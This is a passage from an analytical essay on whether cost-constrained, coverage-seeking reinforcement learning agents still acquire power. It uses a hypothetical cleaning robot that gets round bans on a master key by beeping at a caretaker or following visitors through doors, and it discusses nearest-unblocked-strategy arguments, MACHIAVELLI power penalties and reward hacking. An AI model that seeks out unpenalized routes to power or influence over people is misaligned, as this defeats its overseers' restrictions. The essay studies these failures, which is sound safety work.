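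One of the three games involves power over others. The team earns reward for catching a faster opponent, and hemming it in reduces what it can do. Aydeniz and colleagues penalized only collisions, presumably those between teammates, since they wanted collision-free team behaviour. The team could therefore restrict its opponent to any degree without incurring a cost, and the task rewarded it for doing so.

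### Whether a better explorer has more power

Yang and Spaan also tested whether their constrained explorer helped with later tasks. They used the procedure from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), which trains a *guide* on costs alone, in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. A new agent, the *student*, then starts learning the real task. The student acts until its first unsafe step, then the guide takes over for the rest of the run. The student also earns a bonus for actions that the guide would probably choose. The procedure scales this bonus by the safety weight, so it shrinks as the student becomes safe.

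Yang and Spaan compared students of three guides with agents that learned from scratch in PointGoal, where the robot had to reach a target, and CarButton, where it had to press the right button. Students of the unconstrained MEPOL guide soon earned high rewards but were not clearly safer than agents without a guide. A guide that maximised policy entropy under the constraint explored very little as a result. Its students were entirely safe but did worse at the task than agents without a guide. Students of CEM's guide learned quickly and stayed within the limit.

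The CEM guide had prepared the students for goals that nobody had revealed while it trained. The definitions don't support calling this a gain in power, although usefulness for many goals is close to what POWER measures. POWER averages V\*(s), the best value an ideal agent could achieve from state s, which training doesn't change. Empowerment takes a maximum over the agent's possible choices, whether or not the agent has learned to make them well. A trained robot in the corridor without the key therefore has exactly as much power on both measures as an untrained robot in the same place.

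A more practical measure would be the average of what an agent achieves on each goal after a fixed amount of practice. A good guide would raise this average when practice is short. With unlimited practice, an untrained agent should in principle catch up, whereas no amount of practice lets a robot without a key into a locked room. The transfer result is therefore evidence of skill. There is also little evidence that the guide is useful across many goals, since Yang and Spaan tried only one goal in each of two environments, although Yang and colleagues designed the guide to serve any number of students.

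Skill still matters to the argument about the key because Premise 4 requires the agent to find a route to power that the cost function does not penalize, and an agent that has practised exploring is more likely to find one. Yang and Spaan's hazard constraint did not prevent the agent from gaining this skill.

### Charges for using up a resource

Limits on resource use are nearly as familiar as limits on hazards. Yang and Spaan give battery capacity as a typical budget, and Wolf and colleagues list both resource budgets and safety limits as constraints on real-world exploration. In *UAV Coverage Path Planning under Varying Power Constraints using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a drone's battery sets its movement budget, and the drone learns to cover as much of the target area as it can and still land safely.

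*Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023) lets the drone refill its battery. The drone must cover the whole target area and land in as few steps as possible, on a map where one charge isn't enough. Each move uses one unit of battery. The drone can charge only after landing in a landing zone, and each charging step restores a fixed amount. A safety rule blocks any move that would leave the drone without enough charge to get back and land. This is a coverage objective with a resource limit, though it isn't state entropy, since the drone needs to see each target cell only once. The trained drone learned to fit recharging trips into its survey and found shorter paths than a hand-written rule used for comparison.

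Recharging is a form of acquisition, and a drone visits the charger only because its battery is limited. Designers penalize the drone only for the time recharging takes, and they shouldn't add another penalty, because the mission depends on recharging. A limit on one thing can therefore push an agent towards a resource it would otherwise ignore.

Whether a consumption budget has this effect depends on how consumption is counted. Suppose the cleaning robot may use 100 units of charge a day. If the owners count every unit it draws, recharging doesn't restore the allowance, and a second battery is of no use once the robot has drawn 100 units. The budget then makes batteries less valuable to the robot. If the owners instead subtract the units it gains at the charger, each of those units has a cost of −1. Training turns a negative cost into a reward equal to the multiplier times the amount, so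 the constraint itself rewards the robot for acquiring charge. Yang and Spaan's formal definition allows negative costs, and Wolf and colleagues give the agent a tiny negative cost for every safe tile.

### A penalty on money and influence

A clear example of penalizing gains in power comes from outside the coverage literature. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 human-written, text-based games in which players choose among actions. Its labels include how each choice affects the player's power, which the benchmark divides into physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of restraining agents in ten of these games. It totals the power each agent gains over a game and scales the totals so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

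| Agent | Game points | Power gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty on predicted harm and power-seeking | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Trained for points, half steered by classifiers when playing | 15.6 | 96.4 |
| Steered by classifiers alone | 11.9 | 87.9 |

The agent trained only for points gained 64% more power than the random one. The agent in the third row received a fixed penalty during training whenever a language model predicted that an action was immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. Mujtaba and colleagues took this method from the benchmark's creators. It removed about 90% of the excess power and about 11% of the excess points. Their own method mixes the trained agent's choices with those of classifiers that recognise the unwanted behaviour, without changing the agent itself. It brought power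 below the random level, but at half strength it also removed about 80% of the agent's lead in points.

So researchers can penalize gaining power, and in these games an agent could pursue its goal almost as well under the penalty. It is doubtful how far this applies to coverage seekers. The agents sought points, which each game offers many ways to score, whereas a coverage seeker gains from nearly every new state that power lets it reach. The penalty also covered immoral and harmful acts, so it is unclear how much of the fall in power came from penalizing power itself. The classifiers also learned from labels that people had already given to the forms power could take in these games.

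### The agent's power before and after the constraint

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the comparison on which the argument depends, between the power of a coverage-seeking agent trained with a cost constraint and that of the same agent trained without one. Mujtaba and colleagues measured power with and without a penalty, but in agents without a coverage drive. Lidayan and colleagues measured the empowerment of a coverage seeker, APT, but with no cost constraint. Yang and Spaan reported entropy, costs and, in the later tasks, rewards. Wolf and colleagues reported entropy, constraint violations and how often the pole stayed up. Aydeniz and colleagues reported rewards and costs.

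Researchers can already measure how constraints affect an agent's empowerment. Empowerment, measured as channel capacity, is infinite for a noiseless robot that moves continuously, because the robot could encode unlimited information in ever finer movements. *C-STEP* (2026), a method for training mobile robots safely, deals with this by assuming a little noise that is the same in every state. Empowerment then becomes the logarithm of the volume of the set of states the robot can reach. A researcher could compute that volume, over a fixed number of steps, at each state the constrained and unconstrained agents visit, and compare the averages.

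In most existing environments, the comparison would show little. On a map like BasicNav's, where an agent can reach everything given enough time, it would mostly show which agent spends more time near the edges. The two agents could differ much more in a world with tools, doors or allies, such as Crafter. There the researcher would also have to record what each agent holds at the end of a run, because the robot's owners worry about power that the agent keeps.

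The missing measurement also limits the support for premise 2. The cost functions in these studies didn't penalize acquisition, mostly because there was nothing to acquire. The studies are therefore weak evidence about whether a designer would penalize it in a building where the agent could take a key off the wall.

### Why designers would leave acquisition free

Designers' reasons for their choices are better evidence. Designers write cost functions to prevent accidents, and an agent's power causes no accident until the agent uses it. Taking a key, charging a battery or asking a caretaker for help usually harms nobody, while a fall or a collision is itself harmful. Many tasks also require some acquisition, as the surveying drone's does. Penalizing all acquisition would make the drone fail, and a designer who wants to exempt the useful kinds has to know in advance which they are.

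The remaining reason is that nobody can list all the forms that acquisition may take. Even hazards are hard to list. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) call it "inherently complex" to design a cost function that covers every unsafe manoeuvre a self-driving car might make, such as a risky overtake. They propose learning the cost function from feedback on whole stretches of driving, given between rounds of training, and report results close to those with a known cost function. Learning from feedback helps with acquisition only if the person giving it objects to acquisition. Someone checking a recording of the cleaning robot for accidents will see nothing wrong when it takes a key off a hook.

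A designer can list safe states instead of hazards. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents a method that lets real robots discover varied skills on their own. The user defines a set of safe states by hand, every state outside it has a positive cost, and the method keeps the expected discounted cost of each skill at or below zero. If the cleaning robot's owners left every state in which it holds the key out of their safe set, holding the key would have a positive cost, even if they had never thought about keys. This works only if the state description records the key. If it records only the robot's position and posture, a robot with the key in its tray looks the same as one without it, so the method can't assign a cost to holding the key.

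The obvious objection to premise 2 is that once the owners have thought of the key, they can assign a cost to taking it. Wolf and colleagues' formulation allows any cost on any state or action and extends to several constraints, so the owners could give taking the key its own cost, with a budget of zero. A robot that kept to that budget would never take the key.

If the key shares a budget with the wet floors, its effect on exploration depends on whether the cost applies to taking the key or to holding it. Suppose the robot moves for 1,000 steps a day with a budget of 25, ten rooms are open, and the key opens fifty more, whose doors lock again behind the robot. Travel time is negligible. If *taking* the key has a one-time cost of 1, the robot has 24 left for wet floors and can raise its entropy from 2.30 nats to the full 4.09. If *holding* the key costs 1 per step, the robot can spend at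 most 25 steps a day in the new rooms, or 2.5% of its time. Its entropy then reaches only about 2.46, even if it uses none of its budget on wet floors, so the per-step cost removes about 90% of the entropy the key could add.

Both charges apply only to the key. A robot that beeps at a locked door until the caretaker opens it gets into the same fifty rooms without ever holding a key, so it incurs neither charge.

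## The nearest unblocked strategy argument, premise by premise

The robot that beeps instead of taking the key is an example of a general problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI safety, described it in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Suppose an agent's best option is X, and its designers add a penalty that they believe covers everything bad about X. The agent may then choose X′, the option most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty. Options close to X often share whatever made X attractive, such as the fifty rooms behind the locked doors.

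Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalize any forcible drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out garbage, and the problem seems to be solved. Later the AI becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

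Each ban in the story works until the AI learns of new options. Likewise, if the robot's owners banned the key, months of good behaviour might show only that the robot hadn't yet discovered what happens when it beeps at a locked door.

Some domains have no X′. In tic-tac-toe, treated purely as a logical game, a designer who forbids the centre can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent, since the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and an edge square on two. Yudkowsky expects the problem when the agent searches for whatever meets its criterion, the domain is too rich for the designers to describe all the neighbours of X, and the designers can't fully specify what is valuable in it.

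### Searching for more states

Yudkowsky's standard case is a consequentialist, an agent that picks actions for their results. Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, separates preferences about how the world ends up after a course of action from preferences that also depend on what happens along the way. A coverage drive is of the second kind, since every step of a run counts towards the occupancy. One commenter replied that events along the way are consequences too. Yudkowsky's precondition can be met whether or not a coverage-seeking agent counts as a consequentialist, because it also includes any other search that can move from X to a similar X′. Training is such a search, since it tries out policies and reinforces those that raise the entropy, including any that happen to find another way into the fifty rooms.

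A robot that can't plan can therefore find its substitute only during training. If its owners stop training it and then lock the key away, it won't discover beeping. Even during training, a weak search can miss the substitute, much as Hafner's novelty-driven agents seldom got as far as making a pickaxe.

The precondition holds, but a coverage seeker reacts to most bans differently from an agent with one goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is warmth and its owners forbid the kitchen, the warmest room. The robot moves to the next warmest, perhaps the laundry, and stays there. If the owners of a coverage-seeking robot forbid the kitchen, one of its sixty rooms, its highest possible entropy falls from ln 60 to ln 59, a loss of 0.017 nats. It already visited the laundry as often as any other room, and it gains nothing by favoring the laundry now, because entropy doesn't depend on which rooms are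 alike.

The same robot loses 1.79 nats when the master key is forbidden, about a hundred times as much, because the key led to fifty rooms. Here the robot does have a reason to find a substitute, which has to lead to new rooms but needn't resemble the key. An owner who looks for loopholes by imagining variations on the forbidden act will think of spare and copied keys, but may never think of the caretaker.

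The substitute also doesn't have to be a good one. In the table, ten rooms are open, the owners have forbidden use of the key, another route opens some of the fifty, and travel time is negligible.

| Rooms the other route opens | Highest state entropy | Share of the key's gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.09 | 100% |
| 40 | 3.91 | 90% |
| 25 | 3.56 | 70% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 39% |
| 1 | 2.40 | 5% |

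A coverage-seeking robot gains the same from any ten new rooms, so a caretaker who opens all but ten of a hundred locked doors still gives back 90% of what it lost. A robot with a fixed goal gains nothing from the newly opened rooms if its favourite room stays locked and the new ones are worse than those it already has.

### Counting the neighbours

The entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich when its strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search them all, and when its known rules don't let people easily prove that an event is impossible. It ranks examples by richness, from logical tic-tac-toe through chess and go to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. A game becomes richer when people play it on a physical board. The companion entry *real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess outside its rules, such as bribing or drugging the opponent, or switching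 pieces while he looks away.

A coverage seeker's domain can look smaller than it is. If the designer records only which of the sixty rooms the robot is in, there are just sixty states, and the designer could assign a cost to each. But the robot can still move between rooms in as many ways as the building allows. It could slip in behind a visitor, ride on a delivery trolley, or block a door with a mop so that it never closes. A short state description limits what the robot is scored on without reducing the number of ways it can earn that score.

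The drive also makes this precondition easier to meet than for most agents. An agent with a task can stop exploring once it has a good method, but a coverage seeker's training rewards it for reaching states it has seldom visited, which are often the states its designers have thought about least.

### What the owners object to

Yudkowsky's third precondition explains why chess programs don't need endless patches. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but they can tell a program exactly which final positions are wins. He contrasts this with an imaginary early program that, for some strange reason, kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbade that, it might throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

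State entropy can be defined as exactly as checkmate, so on a literal reading a coverage seeker doesn't meet the third precondition. But the owners want entropy only as a way to get a robot that learns its way around without doing anything they would object to, and they can't write down everything they would object to.

How much this matters depends on what the owners object to. If they object to the robot being in the fifty rooms, they can attach a cost to being there, and the robot incurs it whether it used the key, the caretaker or the trolley. If they object that the robot *could* enter the rooms at any time, or that the caretaker now does as it asks, no single position of the robot corresponds to the objection. Yudkowsky's comparison is the word "poisonous", which covers an enormously complicated set of molecules. People also use the word "access" easily, but the arrangements that amount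 to it have nothing in common that a camera could detect.

### A fence, two equivalent tools and a small world

In the first case, a fence with one gate separates ten garden plots from fifty, and the owners forbid the robot to use the gate. Getting through it would gain the robot 1.79 nats, so the incentive to get round the ban is as strong as it was with the key. If the fence is solid and the robot can't climb it, dig under it or be carried over, there is no X′ and the robot stays among its ten plots. Premise 4, that some route to power still carries no cost, is then false. But if the ban only puts a cost on opening the gate, premise 4 could be true, because the robot can wait for the postman and follow him through. A cost on each step beyond the fence blocks that route as well.

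In the second case, the key and the caretaker each give access to all fifty rooms, and the owners ban the key. The robot can still reach an entropy of 4.09 through the caretaker. Before the ban, the caretaker's help added nothing for a robot that already held the key. After the ban, it adds 1.79 nats, which gives the robot a new reason to influence a person. The owners may well prefer a robot with a key to a robot with a caretaker, because a key does one thing and is returned after use, while a caretaker who responds to beeping can do much else. The opening argument about the master key left this kind of push unproved, although here it comes from a ban on one form of power and not from a fine on a hazard. A fine for wet floors would have the same effect only if the dry routes to the fifty rooms ran through the caretaker.

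The owners would find it hard to notice the change because the robot's cost is zero and its entropy has not fallen. If the cap leaves any slack, the multiplier also drops to zero, as it would if the robot had no incentive to get the key.

The last case is a small closed world. Suppose the simulation contains ten open rooms, fifty locked ones and a key, with no caretaker, and the robot has five possible actions. If the state records whether the robot holds the key, there are again seventy states, which gives 350 combinations of state and action. A designer can check all of them, as in tic-tac-toe, and confirm that the robot gets past a locked door only after picking up the key. A ban on picking it up therefore keeps the robot out of the locked rooms.

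Most experiments on constrained coverage take place in worlds like this or only slightly larger. Even there, a limit can rule out a route to many states, as it did for Wolf and colleagues' cart, which needed room to swing its pole up. A world with written rules can still be too large to check by hand. A commenter on one of the forum posts discussed below gave the example of Eurisko, a program that designed fleets for a naval wargame and several times found a way around the organizers' rule changes.

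### Learning the rule behind the bans

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital. He agreed with most of the argument but took it as a reason to abandon the whole design. He thought a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus an ad hoc penalty looks doomed for many reasons, so sensible people are unlikely to build one. He may be right about advanced AI, but researchers who give a coverage seeker a cost function do build systems of roughly this form, because the Lagrange multiplier turns their cap into a penalty. It therefore still matters what the penalty misses.

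Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on alignment, suggested keeping the bans and having the agent learn what they have in common. His example in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is also a cleaning robot. It breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid breaking white vases. Then it breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and the same happens with other colors. The robot would do better to infer that it shouldn't break any vase. Armstrong notes that even the first ban requires some inference, because it has to apply at all times and places and in any light. He then asks whether a robot could get from "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" to something as distant as "don't imprison small children", and whether it could do so without just learning to manipulate the person who issues the bans. He left both questions open, and later commented under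 the post that he no longer really agreed with it.

One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn the smoothest rule that fits their examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases, so the loophole would be harder for a network to learn. Another commenter answered that this fails badly whenever the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If a person gives reward by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward is the button. A third found the patches unrealistically narrow, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones.

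The vase example supports the optimists' view because vases look alike. Suppose the robot's owners forbid the master key, then the spare key, then a keycard. The simplest rule that covers all three is to leave small door-opening objects alone, which still allows the robot to get into rooms by beeping at the caretaker. To learn the intended rule, the robot would need bans on acts that have nothing in common except that they lead to new rooms, and the owners would have to think of those acts first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly discouraging result with language models. After a reward model was retrained on about 15,000 extra comparisons that marked down the tricks an earlier model had found, the next model still exploited it, mostly with different tricks.

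### Uncertainty about what else is forbidden

A later post, *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong 2019), proposes that the agent treat a ban as evidence of what its designers want. In its example, a robot in a grid world loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches its goal, and 100 points for running over a baby. With only these rules, it steers round the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot learn from a few labelled examples that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby, or 10 points. On its best route, the robot then takes nine turns and runs over two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6 ≈ −12.3.

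People also underestimate how many objects they will turn out to care about. In Armstrong's example, they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six. They stop there, although in hindsight they would object to one in three. A robot that has watched them raise the figure each time can go straight to one in three, and then risks only a single unknown object.

This kind of caution either stops a coverage seeker from exploring or pushes it toward the unfamiliar acts that open the most states. Suppose every act the owners haven't considered has a one-in-three chance of being one to which they would assign a cost of 1, so its expected cost is a third. With a budget of zero, the robot can't take any such act, and exploration ends. With a budget of a third, it can take one. It could look into an unexplored cupboard, which adds one state to its ten and is worth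 0.10 nats, or it could beep at the caretaker, which is worth 1.79. An ideal optimizer beeps, because both acts have the same expected cost and beeping opens more states.

The owners can prevent this by making the possible objection large. A one-in-five chance of an objection worth 1 adds 0.2 to the expected cost, well within a budget of 25 unsafe steps, while the same chance of an objection worth 200 adds 40 and rules the act out. But someone has to suspect that influence over the caretaker might matter that much. Wei Dai, a regular commenter on the LessWrong forum, asked Armstrong how the AI would find out that something is harmful if the designers are certain it is harmless and so include no uncertainty about it. He also argued that an AI that never resolves its uncertainty could waste vast resources on values people don't hold, unless they could shut it down, in which case the protection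 would come mostly from the ability to shut it down. Armstrong replied that he wanted an agent that "doesn't behave too badly" and that the last part of his proposal was aspirational.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, answered Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He doubted that averaging over many slightly wrong goals gives anything better than another slightly wrong goal. An optimizer will still do something terrible by the standards of one candidate goal if that raises the scores of enough others, so without further assumptions the true goal is guaranteed protection only if it has more than half the weight. The true goal also has to be among the candidates. Armstrong responded that the one-half threshold depends on the goal being roughly proportional to resources. If the true goal collapses when some key feature is lost, the average will protect that feature,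 for the same reason that an objection worth 200 rules out the beeping. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary but wasn't sure he wanted one about resources.

The *AISC team report*, a 2023 follow-up to this exchange, adds that the best actions usually lie far from anything the designers have data on, so the agent has to rely on its prior assumptions there. A coverage-seeking agent is routinely in this position. Armstrong later studied how an AI might sensibly extend a concept to situations unlike those it learned from, the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

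### Listing what is permitted

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, that an AI should stay within categories people have actively approved rather than choose among all conceivable policies minus a list of forbidden ones. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes how narrow such categories might be, using a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 and 28. Both "all odd numbers" and "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit these examples, but the second is much narrower, because the first also admits numbers vastly larger than any of them. An AI that learned what a burrito is in this cautious way, from five good ones, might never make a poisonous one, even though nobody had listed the poisons.

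The robot's owners would approve the ten open rooms and the ordinary ways of moving between them. This would rule out beeping at the caretaker even if nobody had thought of it. Yudkowsky warns that a powerful optimizer may find dangerous cases inside even a narrow, simple category. A coverage seeker adds to the difficulty because it aims to spend the same share of its time in every approved state, including any approved by mistake. An agent with one goal might never come near those states.

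## Where a constrained coverage seeker spends its time instead

According to Premise 3, when the owners penalise the robot for being on wet floors, it shifts the time it used to spend there to states that the cost function doesn't penalise. For an ideal optimiser, this follows from the form of the objective, and the same calculation gives the amount of time each of those states gains.

### From a cap to a reward for each state

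Let b be the budget as a share of time, so that 30 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000 give b = 0.03, and let λ be the multiplier. The agent then maximises a single quantity:

H(d) − λ(Σ d(s)c(s) − b)

Wolf and colleagues note that a suitable λ exists for this kind of cost limit if at least one policy stays within the limit.

Suppose the agent spends slightly more time in state s. The entropy changes at the rate −log d(s) − 1, and the penalty changes the total at the rate −λc(s). The −1 is the same for every state, so it can't favour one state over another. Without it, the reward for time in state s is:

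r(s) = −log d(s) − λc(s)

Researchers call r(s) a *pseudo-reward*. An agent can train on it like an ordinary reward, but its value depends on the agent's own behaviour. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove that if the agent keeps training on rewards updated from its past behaviour, as in Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, the average of its policies approaches the best possible behaviour.

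An action's value also depends on the states it leads to. According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the gain from choosing an action more often in some state is the time the agent spends in that state multiplied by the total pseudo-reward it can expect after taking the action. A step into a hazard can therefore be worthwhile if it leads somewhere the robot seldom goes.

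Now suppose the robot could divide its time among the states in any way at all. At the best division, r(s) must be the same everywhere, because otherwise the robot could gain by moving a little time to the state with the higher value. Setting r(s) equal to a constant and solving for d(s) gives:

d(s) = exp(−λc(s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−λc(s)) over all states, so that the shares add up to one. A state with zero cost contributes exp(0) = 1 whatever the multiplier, so all uncharged states get equal time. Nothing in the formula depends on what a state allows the robot to do. A room with the building's main switchboard gets the same share as a broom cupboard.

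Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, derive nearly the same reward from a target distribution p\*(s) that the designer chooses. The agent earns log p\*(s) − log d(s), which trains it to match the target. The researchers suggest that a roboticist could give dangerous states small target values. A cap on hazards has the same effect, with exp(−λc(s))/Z as the target. If the building's layout makes that target impossible to match, the agent matches it as closely as it can.

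### Ten rooms, two of them control rooms

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula. The building has ten rooms. Three are hazardous and cost 1 per step, five are ordinary, and two are control rooms from which the robot could operate doors and lifts. The robot can reach every room freely, and the owners let it spend at most 3% of its time in the hazardous rooms.

| Rooms | Share of time per room, no cap | Share of time per room, 3% cap |
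|---|---|---|
| 3 hazardous | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 ordinary | 0.10 | 0.1386 |
| 2 control | 0.10 | 0.1386 |
| Control rooms together | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| State entropy | 2.30 | 2.06 |

The multiplier is ln(0.1386/0.01) ≈ 2.63. With that value, the pseudo-reward is the same in every room, about 1.98, so the robot cannot gain by dividing its time differently.

The cap moves 27% of the robot's time from hazards to the seven uncharged rooms. Two of those are control rooms, so they get two sevenths of that time, or 7.7 percentage points. The owners' rule was about hazards, but it increased the robot's time in the control rooms by more than a third. The increase is this large because hazards made up three tenths of the building. In a building of sixty rooms with one wet kitchen, banning the kitchen would raise every other room's share from 1.67% to only 1.69%.

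Any positive multiplier λ raises the robot's time in control rooms above the 20% it spent there without a cap. With λ = 1, the robot spends about 14% of its time in hazardous rooms and 24.7% in control rooms. With λ = 5, the figures are 0.3% and 28.5%.

Even a small fixed reward for being in a control room could keep an agent there, whereas the coverage seeker spends 13.9% of its time in each control room, the same as in each ordinary room. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which designers accidentally reward an instrumental state, one that is useful only for reaching another state. Staying there earns a twentieth of the reward at the real goal, but going to the goal commits the agent to a long spell in a state that earns little, so it does best by staying in the instrumental state permanently.

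Wolf and colleagues reward the agent for covering combinations of states and actions evenly. In their formulation, every room offers the same list of actions, so this gives the same shares. If the designer instead listed only the actions possible in each room, rooms with more actions would get more time. For example, if each control room offered twelve actions and every other room four, the control rooms would get 43% of the robot's time without a cap and 53% with one.

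### When the control rooms lie behind the hazards

Now suppose the control rooms open only from the hazardous rooms, and a timer limits the robot to three steps in a control room for each step in a hazardous room. Without a cap, the robot can still divide its time evenly, because spending 30% of it in hazardous rooms allows up to 90% in control rooms. With the 3% cap, it can spend at most 9% of its time in control rooms. It divides the other 88% among the five ordinary rooms, and its entropy is about 1.95.

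The same cap that raised control-room time from 20% to 27.7% in the open building lowers it to 9% when the control rooms lie behind the hazards. A looser cap can raise it even in that layout.

| Time allowed in hazardous rooms | Control-room time, open building | Control-room time, behind hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no restriction) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 8.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
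| 5% | 27.1% | 15.0% |
| 3% | 27.7% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 28.6% | 0% |

As the cap tightens to 8.7%, the robot still passes through the hazardous rooms often enough to get its even share of the control rooms, and that share grows. Below 8.7%, the cap limits how often the robot can pass through. Control-room time drops below its original 20% only when the cap is below 6.7%, because 6.7% multiplied by three steps is 20%.

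Under the 3% cap, the robot still has a reason to enter the control rooms, and only the penalty on hazardous steps keeps it out. A step in a control room earns a pseudo-reward of 3.10, compared with 1.74 in an ordinary room. The multiplier has risen to about 6.96, so a step in a hazardous room earns 4.61 − 6.96 ≈ −2.35. One hazardous step followed by three control-room steps therefore earns 6.95, about the same as four steps in ordinary rooms.

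Suppose a builder adds a free door from one ordinary room to the control rooms, with the same timer. The robot spends 13.9% of its time in that ordinary room, which allows it to spend up to 41.6% in the control rooms. This is more than it needs, so it again spends 27.7% of its time there, as it did in the open building, and the protective effect is lost.

Without a cap, the new door would add nothing to the robot's entropy, because the robot could already divide its time evenly by going through the hazards. With the 3% cap, the door adds 0.11 nats. So a hazard constraint can reduce or increase time in powerful states, depending on whether the robot must pass through charged states to reach them and, if it must, on how tight the cap is.

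### Whether the fine makes the key more useful

The same reasoning shows that the master key can add more to the robot's score when wet floors carry a fine than when they don't. Suppose one of the ten open rooms is a wet kitchen. Without a fine, the key to the other fifty rooms adds 1.79 nats, as before. If the owners ban the kitchen, the key raises the highest possible entropy from ln 9 to ln 59, a gain of 1.88. If they banned five hazardous rooms out of the ten, the key would add ln(55/5) ≈ 2.40.

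The fine on wet floors therefore makes the key more valuable, as long as the key and the rooms it opens are dry. The ban leaves the robot with fewer states, and fifty new rooms add proportionally more to nine than to ten. With a single wet kitchen, the key's value rises by only about 5%. This increase changes an ideal optimiser's behaviour only if something else counts against taking the key, such as a long walk or a separate fine. Otherwise, the robot takes the key with or without the ban. For a trained agent, a larger gain could also make finding the key during training more likely.

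If the key hangs in the wet kitchen, a complete ban on wet steps keeps the robot away from it. But with a budget of even a few wet steps, the robot can cross the floor once, take the key and use the rest of the budget elsewhere.

### One visit and many days

In the second layout, the cap reduced control-room time because each hazardous step allowed only three steps inside. With the same 3% cap, if a hazardous step allowed seven steps inside, control-room time would be 21%, slightly more than without a cap. If it allowed ten, the cap would no longer limit entry, and control-room time would reach the full 27.7%. With a key or a permanent switch, a single crossing allows an unlimited number of later steps.

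Time spent in a powerful state is a good stand-in for power only when the power ends when the agent leaves. If a console works only while the robot stands at it, a rise from 20% to 27.7% of its time there is a real increase in influence. But if the control room has a switch that permanently unlocks the doors, the robot gains the same access whether it spends 9% or 27.7% of its time there. Pressing the switch takes one step, and 9% of a 1,000-step run is 90 steps.

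A budget of less than one unsafe step doesn't rule out the visit either, because the cap applies to the average over many runs. Suppose the switch is one hazardous step away and the budget is 0.1 unsafe steps a day. The robot can cross on one day in ten, chosen at random, so after 30 days the chance that it has crossed at least once is about 96%. If the building resets every night, as most simulators do, the robot loses the access again, but in a real building it keeps it.

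This kind of random choice between whole days is a normal result of training. Lee and colleagues' method returns policies from different stages of training, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. The robot could spend one day entirely in ordinary rooms and another entirely in a control room, and still have the occupancy in the table.

Unfinished training adds to this unevenness. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent that responds only to its latest rewards can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Averaging over all earlier rounds prevents this. Without averaging, the latest policy could concentrate on whichever rooms the robot had recently neglected. In the second layout, where each control room gets 4.5% of the robot's time and each ordinary room 17.6%, the neglected rooms include the control rooms.

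A designer can't avoid the problem by saving the final pseudo-rewards and training a new robot on them. In the open ten-room building, every room has a final pseudo-reward of 1.98, so a robot trained on these fixed rewards would score the same whether it divided its time evenly or stayed in one control room all day. Zahavy and colleagues prove that no fixed reward reproduces certain objectives of this kind, including entropy.

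### Travel and slippery floors

A real robot can't divide its time in just any way. Zahavy and colleagues describe the possible divisions with balance conditions. In the long-run case, the time spent in each state must match the time that flows into it from other states. If every room opened only onto the same corridor and the robot had to move at every step, it would spend half its time in the corridor whatever the multiplier.

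Unreliable movement also spreads the cost of a hazard to the states around it. Suppose that in the open ten-room building, one step in ten in a control room ends in a slip that costs 1. Each step there then has an expected cost of 0.1, even though the owners never assigned a cost to the control room. With the 3% cap, the formula gives a multiplier of about 3.96 and a total control-room share of about 21%, compared with 27.7% without slips. Most of the time taken from hazards now goes to the ordinary rooms.

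So powerful states next to hazards gain less than an equal share of the time the agent no longer spends in hazards, and safe states further away gain more. Yang and Spaan's heat maps fit the general pattern, since the constrained agent spreads over the safe area. They don't test the claim about powerful states, because the environments contained no control rooms.

The formula describes the best solution to the problem but doesn't guarantee that training finds it. Premise 3 would still be false for a robot that had learned to avoid everything unfamiliar.

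### An objective that leaves out something people value

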